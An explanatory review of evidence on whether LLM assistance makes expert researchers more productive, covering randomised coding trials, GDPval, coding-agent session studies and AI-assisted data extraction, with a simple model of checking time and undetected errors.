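# Does LLM assistance make expert researchers more productive? The evidence by task and by user behaviour

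## What does it mean for an LLM to make an expert more productive?

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and answers requests in words, code or mathematics. Researchers, clinicians and software developers use LLMs to write programs, collect facts from papers, look for mistakes in other people's studies and work through derivations. In *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call the LLM's role that of an assistant when the human sets every goal and verifies every output. An expert, meaning a person trained and practised in the task, is well placed to verify the output, but verifying takes time and sometimes fails.

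Productivity usually means output per hour of work, which is easy to measure in a call centre. It is harder to measure for a researcher, because the output also has to be correct. If a researcher compiles a table of results from forty clinical trials an hour faster but one number is wrong, they may not have saved any time.

### Time, quality, error and value

Four separate quantities matter when judging whether an LLM makes an expert more productive. Time per task is the time from receiving the task to handing over the finished result, including prompting, waiting and checking. Quality is how good the result is by the standards of the field, usually as a grader scores it. The rate of serious error is how often the finished work contains a mistake that would change a conclusion or make the work's owner send it back. Value is how much useful work a person produces in a week or a month.

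A draft's quality is a separate matter from whether it contains a serious error. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, had professionals compare models' work with that of human experts on tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals preferred the work of GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, to the expert's 39% of the time. When the researchers sorted the graders' reasons, they found factual errors in 2.2% of GPT-5's samples, and missing content and broken formatting in about 5% each. So a draft can lose on quality without being wrong. A clear, well-organised summary that contains one wrong dose is more worrying.

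Speed and correctness can also move in opposite directions. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports both for several published trials. In one of them, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants GPT-4 and a task chosen to lie outside what the model did well. Consultants without the model took 37.7 minutes and got the answer right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and got it right 60.0% of the time. By contrast, physicians with GPT-4 in a trial by Goh and colleagues spent 119 seconds longer on each case, and their reasoning scores rose by 6.5%.

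Whether it is worth saving time by accepting more errors depends on how much work an error causes later. Lijo computes a break-even point by dividing the minutes saved by the extra errors let through. For the consultants, that is 11.5 minutes divided by 0.245, or about 47 minutes. The assistance saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than that, which seems unlikely once a client has acted on a consulting recommendation. *Queue & AI* (2026), a theoretical study of workflows, adds that errors that pass review come back as rework, often for someone else, so average time saved per task can overstate what an organisation gains.

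Value is harder to measure, because people change what they do when some tasks start to take less time. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives a worked example. A software engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Each takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but does not speed up documents. The engineer still splits the day evenly and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

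The tasks the engineer used to do in an eight-hour day would now take six hours, a gain of 33%. The tasks the engineer now does in a day would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between these figures, provided the engineer allocates time sensibly and knows which tasks AI speeds up. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises by 41%. The three figures differ more when the speedup is larger. When a pull request falls from five hours to one, METR gets gains of 67% on the old tasks, 200% on the new ones and 124% in value.

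The speed gain (how much less time a given task takes) and the value gain (how much more useful work a person produces in a given period) need separate names because they can differ widely. A researcher may use an LLM to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand, but the project may hardly need a dashboard. Speed can also understate value, because it doesn't count important analysis that nobody would have attempted without help. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the workers reported a median speed gain of 3x but a median value gain of 1.4x to 2x, depending on how the question was asked. These are self-reports, and in a trial that measured AI's effect on working time, participants misjudged that effect by 40 percentage points.

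### Why experts gain differently from novices

Some of the best-known evidence for large productivity gains comes from people who were not yet good at their jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early LLM. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

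Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour the explanation that the assistant had learned the habits of the best agents and its suggestions spread them to others. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't, and the language of weaker agents became more like that of stronger ones. Agents who already worked that way had little to learn from the suggestions and could do worse by following them.

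*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials, finds the same pattern across other trials. Weaker workers caught up where the AI supplied expertise they lacked or where its output was reliably good, and harm appeared where users had to decide for themselves what to accept. The weaker workers' gains do not seem to come entirely from handing the work to the AI. In the randomised experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants with less education gained more from AI, and they did no worse than the comparison group once the experimenters took it away.

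An expert's gain therefore has to come mostly from spending less time on typing, searching and tedious reading, or from a first attempt that is quicker to correct than to write. This gain can be smaller than a non-expert's and can come on different tasks. In a randomised experiment with AI design tools, *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), product managers saved time on the simpler tasks, while professional designers saved time only on the most complex task and showed no significant saving overall.

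Experts differ from novices in being able to tell a good draft from a bad one. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers Microsoft's rollout of coding agents, LLM systems that write, run and revise code over many steps with little prompting. One developer there thought the tools suited senior engineers best because they can divide work into pieces and review each one, while juniors "don't know what they don't know". That is one person's opinion, but the arithmetic below depends on this ability to judge a draft.

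This argument assumes that the expert knows more than the model, which was a safe assumption with GPT-3 but becomes less safe with each new generation. When a model knows things the expert does not, the expert has trouble checking its output, much as a novice would.

### What a trial can establish

We learn little about the effect of LLMs by comparing people who use them with people who don't, since keen users may be younger, faster or working on easier problems. A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning assistance to people or tasks. With enough people or tasks, the two groups differ systematically only in whether they get assistance, so the difference in their results estimates its average effect.

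The estimate comes with a confidence interval, a range that shows how much chance could have affected it. If researchers repeated a trial many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals they computed would contain the true average effect. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI. The interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, which is consistent with either a trivial slowdown or a severe one.

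Randomising tasks makes the comparison fair only among the tasks that enter the trial, so leaving tasks out can still cause selection bias. This happened in a follow-up trial that METR began in August 2025 (METR, 2026). Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. But between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were leaving some tasks off the list because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take twenty hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Other developers refused to take part at all. The trial was losing the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, so METR thinks its estimate of the gain is probably too low.

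Even a well-run trial has two limitations that matter for experts. Nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without help, so a trial measures an average effect and reveals little about how many tasks the LLM helped with. A trial that records only time will also count the time saved by leaving a mistake unchecked as a gain. To catch such mistakes, Lijo proposes having someone audit the finished work from both groups without knowing which group produced it.

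### A simple model of time and undetected error

Checking an LLM's draft takes time but catches errors, and a simple model relates the two. Suppose a task takes an expert H minutes without help. With an LLM, the expert spends M minutes on prompting and R minutes on checking the draft. The draft is right with probability p. The expert catches a wrong draft with probability d, and then discards it and does the whole task by hand.

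The expert always pays M + R. A redo happens only when the draft is wrong and the check catches it, which has probability (1 − p)d, and it costs H. So:

**Expected time = M + R + (1 − p)dH**

An error survives when the draft is wrong and the check misses it:

**Undetected error rate = (1 − p)(1 − d)**

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study. The task takes two hours by hand (H = 120) and five minutes to prompt (M = 5).

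| Case | Draft right (p) | Checking time (R) | Errors caught (d) | Expected time | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafts, careful check | 0.8 | 25 min | 0.9 | 51.6 min | 2% |
| Good drafts, a glance | 0.8 | 5 min | 0.3 | 17.2 min | 14% |
| Poor drafts, careful check | 0.3 | 40 min | 0.9 | 120.6 min | 7% |

With good drafts and a careful check, the expert finishes in well under half the time. Replacing the careful check with a glance saves another 34.4 minutes per task, partly because the check is shorter and partly because an expert who misses mistakes never has to fix them. But it also leaves 12 more undetected errors in every hundred tasks. By Lijo's break-even calculation, the glance is worthwhile only if the harm from an undetected error is equivalent to losing less than about 287 minutes, a little under five hours. That may well be true for a throwaway script, but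 it almost certainly isn't for a number that goes into a treatment guideline.

When drafts are poor, the expert saves no time. Checking takes longer, and the expert discards most drafts and does the task by hand after losing 45 minutes. At those settings, the LLM saves time only when p exceeds about 0.31, and the finished work still contains undetected errors 7% of the time.

Better drafts help only up to a point, because the expert still has to prompt the model and check its output. In the careful case, a model that was always right would still leave 30 minutes of work, so the speedup could not exceed four times unless the expert checked less. The time saved also depends a good deal on how fast the person works without the model. Someone who could do the task by hand in half an hour would save nothing even with perfect drafts, while a novice who needed five hours would save most of that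 time. Specialists are often in the first situation. METR (2026) estimated time savings from its own staff's transcripts with a coding agent, and warned that its estimates were probably too high because they assumed a generic experienced engineer, and people are usually quicker than that at the work they specialise in.

The model treats R and d as separate inputs, though longer checking catches more errors. Lijo links them with a curve from search theory, in which the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with checking time, so the first minutes catch the most. If 25 minutes of checking catches 90% of errors, the curve gives about 37% for five minutes, not far from the 30% assumed for a glance.

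This calculation leaves out several factors. The expert may reject a correct draft. If that happened to one correct draft in ten, the careful case would take 61.2 minutes instead of 51.6. The expert may also salvage part of a wrong draft. If a repair took half as long as a fresh start, the careful case would drop from 51.6 minutes to 40.8.

The most important omission for a fair comparison is the expert's own error rate. Suppose unaided experts get this task wrong 5% of the time, including when they redo it. The careful user then ends up with errors in 2.9% of tasks, so they work faster and make fewer errors than they would alone. The user who glances ends up with errors in 14.3%. Without the unaided error rate, readers can't tell whether "2% of errors got through" is better or worse than working alone.

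Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, use a fuller model of this kind that includes the worker's errors and lets the worker choose how carefully to check. They find that quality can fall even when the worker behaves rationally and judges the AI accurately. Checking takes effort from the worker, but most of the harm from a mistake falls on the institution, so a worker who is poor at spotting errors may sensibly decide not to check. Small differences in checking ability can move workers from careful verification to none.

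### How GDPval estimated the time saved

The best-known estimate of this type is in *GDPval*. Patwardhan and colleagues combined separately measured times rather than timing experts at work with an LLM. Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand (H), a figure they reported themselves and reviewers checked. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes (R). For one attempt followed by a redo if needed, the expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is now the model's drafting time and w is the share of tasks on which graders rated the model's work better than the professional's.

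GPT-5 produced a draft in about four and a half minutes, 90 times faster than the professionals. With w = 0.39, the formula gives an expected time of about 360 minutes, a speedup of 1.12 times. If the professional keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the speedup rises to 1.39 times. GPT-4o, an older model, drafted 327 times faster than the professionals, but only 12.5% of its drafts won, so using it slowed the professional to 0.87 times the unaided speed.

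The formula is the simple model with d set to 1, so that review catches every bad draft, and with "right" replaced by "better than the professional's own work". Assuming perfect review makes the estimate optimistic because it leaves out undetected errors, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that the estimate also omits the consequences of catastrophic mistakes. The strict standard for a good draft, however, lowers the estimate. When other experts re-examined the GPT-5 work that had lost to the professional's, they rated only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". As a rough calculation, redoing only the bad and catastrophic drafts would bring the speedup to about 2.2 times, but some of the work handed over would be weaker than the expert's own.

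Because of this uncertainty, Lijo gives a range for the speedup from one attempt with GPT-5. The speedup is 1.12 times if repairing a failed draft takes as long as redoing the task, and 3.56 times if it takes no time. The upper figure is 404 minutes divided by the time for drafting and review, so it would also hold for a model that never failed.

GPT-5's win rate is out of date. In a 2026 update, Patwardhan and colleagues report that the best model matched or beat the professionals in roughly 74% of comparisons. If ties count as good enough and drafting and review times stay the same, the one-attempt speedup would rise to about 1.85 times. Reviewing the work would then take about half of the time still needed.

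## Do LLM tools speed up expert programming and data analysis?

Early experiments with LLM programming tools mostly found large gains. In one by Peng and colleagues, developers with an assistant finished 56% faster, but their task was to write a short program from scratch, a very basic web server. Much professional programming consists of changing large existing programs. METR's 2025 trial tested LLM tools on that kind of work and found a 19% slowdown.

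### Sixteen developers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, which averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years and made about 1,500 changes. METR paid them $150 an hour for work they already wanted to do.

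Each developer listed bug fixes, new features and other tasks, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. If AI was allowed, the developer could use any AI tool but didn't have to. Otherwise, the developer had to work without LLMs. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in LLM, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

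The recorded time covered all the developer's active work until the change was ready to go into the project, including revisions after another developer had reviewed it. Reviewers on these projects are strict, so developers could not save much time by submitting careless code. Revisions took an average of 15 minutes with AI and nine without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 19% slowdown is an adjusted figure. In the raw averages tasks took 34% longer with AI, but the coin had happened to send slightly harder tasks to the AI side. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

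**log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)**

Here AI is 1 when the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The forecast is a proxy for the task's difficulty, and because developers made it before the coin flip, the flip cannot have influenced it. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 gives the 19% increase. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI, although as a group they believed afterwards that it had saved them time.

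The slowdown holds up well against the obvious objections to how it was measured. Developers reported their own times, but on the tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recorded length and 24% by reported time. Some changes were still waiting for review when the trial ended. When Becker and colleagues added an hour of revision to every such task in one condition and none in the other, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%. In 54 recordings, they found three uses of AI on tasks where it was forbidden. Among developers who finished everything they had agreed to do, the slowdown was 21%.

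### Why the tasks took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five and against six, but could not settle the other nine. They warn against relying heavily on any one explanation because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

The screen recordings give the most direct evidence of where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead, they spent time prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it, and they were idle somewhat more. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. If a task took 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, reviewing and waiting would account for roughly 15 of the 19 extra minutes, before counting any prompting. The tools therefore can't have saved much time on the rest of the work.

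The AI's drafts were often poor. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. All said they had to modify the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three-quarters read every line. One spent at least an hour trying to get the AI to solve a problem, then threw the result away and did the task by hand. This is close to the poor-drafts case in the simple model above.

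Some drafts failed because the models lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. One developer knew that a particular line had to stay because older data depended on it, but had no easy way to tell the model. Other developers found that the tools changed unrelated parts of large files. METR also had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often write the core of a fix for these projects but left out documentation or important tests. The projects would not accept a change without these, although a short program for private use could do without them.

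The developers were also fast without help. The slowdown was larger on tasks that they had rated beforehand as familiar or as needing little looking up. One developer, speaking of code that a specialist maintains, saw "no way agent mode can do better than me". But some reported saving a lot of time on tasks where they were beginners. Another developer, who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes), thought that the work would have taken three more hours without AI.

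Developers kept using AI even though it slowed them down and they were free not to. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the developers overestimating how much it helped. The developers could still tell which tasks suited AI better. The slowdown shrank steadily as the saving they expected rose, and AI caused no slowdown on the third of tasks where they expected the largest savings. But they used it on too many of the other tasks.

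There is little evidence for the popular alternative explanation that the developers were slowed by lack of practice, though only 44% had used Cursor before. Those who had used it were slowed about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor use did work faster with AI. But that is a single person, and relying on AI for long enough may also make someone slower without it, which would produce the same result.

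Developers may also have done more within each task. With AI they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, though that difference could be due to chance and longer code isn't always better. If the extra lines were useful, comparing only completion times makes AI look worse than it was. However, the developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. A simpler possibility is that some developers accepted slower work because it was easier. Several said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

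The interval of 2% to 39% accounts only for chance within this trial, not for how the effect might differ beyond these 16 people. The reanalysis *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, posted on the forum LessWrong, adds a term for how much the effect would vary if others repeated the trial elsewhere. One trial can't reveal that variation, so the reanalysis estimates it from collections of medical and economic trials. The estimate for METR's own setting hardly changes, but the probability that AI slowed developers on average across such settings is only 66% to 79%. Based on the economic trials, the average effect could plausibly be anything from 55% less time to 193% more. These figures assume that programming trials vary about as much as trials of drugs or economic policies, and there are too few programming trials to check that. Widening the uncertainty still seems right, because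 a trial of 16 maintainers of mature projects provides little evidence about a researcher writing a new script.

### The late-2025 follow-up

By the second half of 2025, many open-source developers had moved on to coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeat of the trial that METR began in August 2025. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks across 143 projects.

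With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new developers (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero change.

The estimate for the returning developers moved from a clear slowdown to a probable speed gain, which fits with better tools. The new developers' smaller gain is harder to explain. They came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, and if the first trial's explanations are right, the gain should be larger there than in big, mature code. But the intervals are so wide that the difference may well be chance.

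METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its own data only very weak evidence of how much, mainly because the study lost keen AI users and the tasks they most wanted AI for. Other problems also bias the estimate, though not all in the same direction.

| Problem | Likely effect on the measured speed gain |
|---|---|
| Developers who won't work without AI stay out of the trial | Too small |
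| Developers who take part hold back tasks they want AI for | Too small |
| Pay falls from $150 to $50 an hour | Too small, because fewer people will put up with working without AI |
| Developers abandon tasks after the coin forbids AI | Too small, if the abandoned tasks were the slow ones |
| Developers do other work while an agent runs | Unclear; depends on which minutes they report |
| The quality of the finished work differs with and without AI | Unclear; depends on which is better |

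The first two rows assume that people who expect a lot from AI gain more from it. The first trial could cast doubt on this, because developers expected a gain and got a loss. But the same developers were right about which tasks suited AI better, so the tasks they held back from the second trial were probably ones where it helped more than average.

Unfinished tasks can distort the comparison even when tasks are assigned at random. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. If developers drop tasks that turn out to take a long time without AI, the remaining no-AI tasks will be the quicker ones, and AI will look less useful than it is.

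Time spent on a task is also hard to define when developers run agents in parallel. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and the 50 minutes in between on something else. Reporting the full hour makes AI look slower than it was, while reporting ten minutes leaves out any time lost switching between the two jobs. METR says these reports are unreliable but doesn't say in which direction.

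Neither trial included the time spent reviewing code changes. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that code reviews took longer after firms adopted coding agents, so some of the time developers save may be offset by the extra time their colleagues spend on review.

### How much the missing tasks could matter

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to look for differences in gains between tasks and between developers. If gains vary a lot within the sample, it is more plausible that the people and tasks missing from it had large gains.

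TFD estimates a speed gain of 6% over the whole sample. The gain was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD also fitted a model that estimates a separate effect for each developer and pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. In that model, the largest estimated gain for any developer was 25%. TFD gives no uncertainty intervals for these figures. It chose the one-hour cut-off partly because this produced a larger difference, so the 12% figure is probably too high.

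To gauge what selection might hide, TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. It assigned the missing tasks the extra gain of the high-expectation tasks, and the missing developers the gain of the best developer in the sample. The overall figure rose to about 20%.

These assumptions are partly generous, because the developers who withheld tasks withheld only some of them, and METR believes that selection affected only a minority of developers. But they may also be too cautious, because the missing tasks may be unlike any in the sample. The developer who avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI was describing a 90% saving. Suppose such tasks made up a tenth of a developer's workload, measured in hours by hand, and AI saved 6% on everything else. The total saving would then be about 14%, more than double the measured one. A few tasks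 with very large savings can matter more than a general tendency, and these are the tasks that developers least want to do by hand.

So the late-2025 data are consistent with a small gain on typical tasks and a large gain for some people. A much larger average gain is also possible, but these data can't establish it.

### A trial in which everyone has AI

METR listed several ways around the problem, including higher pay and shorter, more intensive trials. It could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, but then even more of the developers keen on AI would refuse to take part. Another option was to give everyone the same fixed task so that nobody could hold tasks back.

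METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this last kind. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. They were randomly assigned to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-times speedup.

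Everyone in the pilot had a model, so no one had to give up AI to take part. The pilot therefore measures the gain from a newer model over an older one, and doesn't estimate how either compares with working without AI. One can't multiply the 1.8 by the gains from late 2025, because the tasks are too different. Open-source maintainers had to satisfy human reviewers who cared about style, tests and old data, while a participant in the pilot could time the script and see at once whether a change had helped. One would expect an LLM to do best on tasks where results are this easy to check.

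Measuring the gain in hours can also make a modest lead in results look large, if the last hours of such work bring only small improvements. Even so, changing the model produced a large enough gain that estimates from 2025 are a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

Some estimates for current researchers are higher but rest on less direct evidence. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that Anthropic's researchers plausibly gain more than 2x from coding agents. He used an economic model to infer this from the company's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Nobody timed the researchers with and without the agents.

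### Researchers who write code for their own studies

Most researchers who program are not software developers. They write code to clean a dataset or estimate a model, and often no one else ever runs it. Much of what slowed METR's developers, such as strict reviewers and a million lines of older code, does not apply to them. However, the direct evidence on this group is weaker.

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March 2026. Of those surveyed, 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists and 4% among education researchers. The most common use was writing code to analyse data, which 97% of agent users and 77% of other AI users reported. Doctoral students and postdocs used agents more than twice as often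 as tenured professors.

Anthropic compared the agent users' output over the previous six months with that of others in the same discipline and career stage. The agent users had posted about 75% more working papers, or roughly half a paper more each. They had also started about 10% more empirical projects and sent out more grant proposals, but they had not submitted more papers to journals.

Anthropic warns against reading the 75% as an effect of the agents, since early adopters may have been more productive already. The timing is also a reason for doubt, because interest in Claude Code took off in late December 2025, about two months before the survey. A researcher who adopted it then had worked without it for most of the six months, and a working paper usually takes longer than six months. If agents caused the whole difference, one might expect it to appear first in new projects, but it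 is much larger for finished drafts. Agents may have helped people finish papers that were nearly done, but it seems at least as likely that many of these researchers were already posting more.

The sample also leans towards enthusiasts, because Anthropic recruited people for a study that offered access to its paid accounts. That study includes a randomised experiment that gives researchers access to Claude Code. The experiment was still running, with no published results, when Anthropic reported the survey on 27 May 2026. Anthropic plans to assess the content of the work as well as its quantity. Until results appear, the survey is better evidence of who uses coding agents than of what they gain.

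### What expertise adds when an agent writes the code

Coding agents do much of what used to require programming skill, which raises the question of whether expertise still helps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

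Anthropic had a Claude model read each transcript and rate the user's expertise on a five-point scale. The rating depended on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user. It measures expertise in the task rather than the person's general expertise, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. Someone can also count as an expert without having programmed before, such as an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices when it breaks one.

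The strictest measure counted a session as successful only if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, a saved change that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. By this measure, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher succeeded in 28% to 33%. Novices achieved at least partial success in 77% of sessions, and the other users did so in 91% to 92%. These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month, and separate users in software jobs from others.

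Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate users, and experts did only a little better than intermediates. The difference between experts and novices was clearest in sessions with errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, where 15% of experts still reached verified success, compared with 4% of novices. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Experts also got more from each prompt, with a typical one leading to 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices.

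Training in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven percentage points of the software group. This suggests that knowing the subject is enough for a biologist or an economist to direct an agent reasonably well.

These measures are partly circular because the expertise rating and the outcome come from the same transcript. A user may look less expert because the session went badly and the agent kept correcting them. Experts may also ask for tests more often, and those tests count as evidence of success. Anthropic raises a similar doubt about managers, who scored highest on verified success but may be more likely to say so when they get what they want. The gap in partial success between novices and others depends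 less on such evidence, so it is harder to dismiss, though a model also judged partial success.

The session data are compatible with METR's early-2025 trial, in which developers lost the most time on the tasks they knew best, because the two studies measure different things. Anthropic counted how often people succeeded with an agent, and METR compared the time tasks took with and without AI. In the simple model, expertise raises the chance that a draft is right (p), because the expert asks for the right thing, and the chance of catching a bad one (d). It also lowers the time the task would take by hand (H), which leaves less to save. An expert can therefore succeed with an agent more often than a novice and still save less time.

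This suggests that the largest gains should go to people who know their subject well but program slowly. In the earlier example with good drafts and a careful check, a specialist who could program an analysis in one hour would finish in about 41 minutes with the LLM. A colleague who understood the data equally well but needed four hours to program the analysis would finish in about 73 minutes, saving far more time. Many researchers are probably closer to the colleague than to METR's developers.

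The example assumes that both catch nine wrong drafts in ten, which is doubtful for someone who can't easily read the code. An economist will notice an unemployment rate of 60%, but may not notice that the agent dropped every household with a missing income and so moved a coefficient from 0.21 to an equally plausible 0.26. If the user then thanks the agent and closes the session, Anthropic's measure can record the session as a verified success.

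## Does an LLM speed up extracting and summarising research evidence?

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question and combines their results. Reviewers need the same facts from every study, such as how many people took part, what treatment they received and how many got better. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024) defines extraction as transcribing such data into standardised tables.

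A reviewer finds each fact in the paper and enters it in a table. To check the entries, either two people extract everything independently and compare their tables, or one person extracts and another verifies each entry against the paper. Cochrane, whose standards many medical reviewers follow, requires two independent extractions for data on outcomes, according to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026). An LLM can fill in the table in seconds, so the time saved depends mainly on how long the checking takes.

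### Why a blank is harder to check than an entry

Checking an LLM's entries is quick when each comes with a quotation and a page number, because the checker only has to read one passage. Otherwise, the checker has to search the paper, which can take almost as long as extracting the data by hand. Elicit, which sells software for systematic reviews, argues that this searching takes up much of the time AI saves.

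Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested how reliable such pointers are. They gave three tools 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe, and asked for a table with a supporting quotation from each article. A script then looked for every quotation in the articles. Codex and Claude Code quoted word for word every time, and nearly all their page numbers were right. NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents, altered the wording of seven of its 101 quotations. It gave the wrong page for 52 of the 94 it copied exactly.

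A tool can quote an article correctly and still misinterpret it. All three tools identified the 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in substance, but they also wrongly counted 40% to 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantive discussions. To correct these errors, a checker has to understand how the article uses the term, which takes longer than finding the quoted sentence.

Omissions are even harder to check, because the checker has to look everywhere the missing information might be. Confirming that a trial had 412 participants takes one sentence of reading, but confirming that the paper doesn't report how many people dropped out means searching the whole paper, including footnotes and supplements. Checkers are also less likely to question a blank cell, since blanks are often correct. Incomplete lists are even harder to notice. If a trial reports nine side effects and the LLM lists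 seven, each of the seven can have a perfect quotation. In the simple model of time and undetected error, pointers make wrong entries quicker to check and easier to catch, but help little with missing ones.

### Research coordinators and trial protocols

Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, tested information extraction from clinical trial protocols, which set out how a trial will run and can exceed 100 pages. The participants were 13 clinical research coordinators, who work from these protocols. Most had one to three years of experience.

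Each coordinator worked on two protocols, chosen at random from 23. For each protocol, they filled in a spreadsheet covering four of six categories of information, also chosen at random. They started one protocol with an empty spreadsheet and the other with a spreadsheet already filled in by an AI system, which they had to review, complete and correct. The order of these two tasks was random. The AI system split each protocol into chunks, retrieved those relevant to each question and passed them to GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model.

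The median time per protocol was 90 minutes with AI and 150 without, a 40% reduction. The means were 121 and 168 minutes, a 28% reduction. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008 in a one-sided test), but the coordinators reported their own times.

The coordinators also scored higher with AI, by a Hedges' g of 0.53. This means the average AI-assisted task scored about half a standard deviation higher than the average unassisted one, after a correction for small samples. If scores followed a bell curve, that would put it above roughly 70% of unassisted tasks. Across all 97 completed tasks, scores averaged about 73 out of 100 with AI and 63 without.

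The gain was very uneven. The table compares the coordinators' scores with those Babaeipour and colleagues measured separately for the same AI system without human correction.

| Information | By hand | With AI | AI system alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events | 45.5 | 76.3 | 78.0 |
| Interventions | 55.5 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| General information | 74.2 | 80.1 | 76.1 |
| Schedule of visits | 66.0 | 68.6 | 71.3 |
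| Site requirements | 49.3 | 50.0 | 46.2 |
| Eligibility criteria | 97.0 | 94.3 | 77.6 |

The coordinators gained most on adverse events, where the relevant passages are scattered through the protocol. Working by hand, they often left such fields empty. They also made copying errors, such as writing "TPI 28" for the drug TPI 287.

In most categories, though, the coordinators' corrections hardly improved on the AI's output. The exception was eligibility criteria, where they raised the score from 78 to 94. Protocols usually list these criteria in one place, so a coordinator can compare that list with the AI's and see what is missing. This fits the argument about omissions. However, each of the coordinators' scores is based on only five to eleven tasks, while the AI's scores cover nearly all the protocols, so small differences between them mean little.

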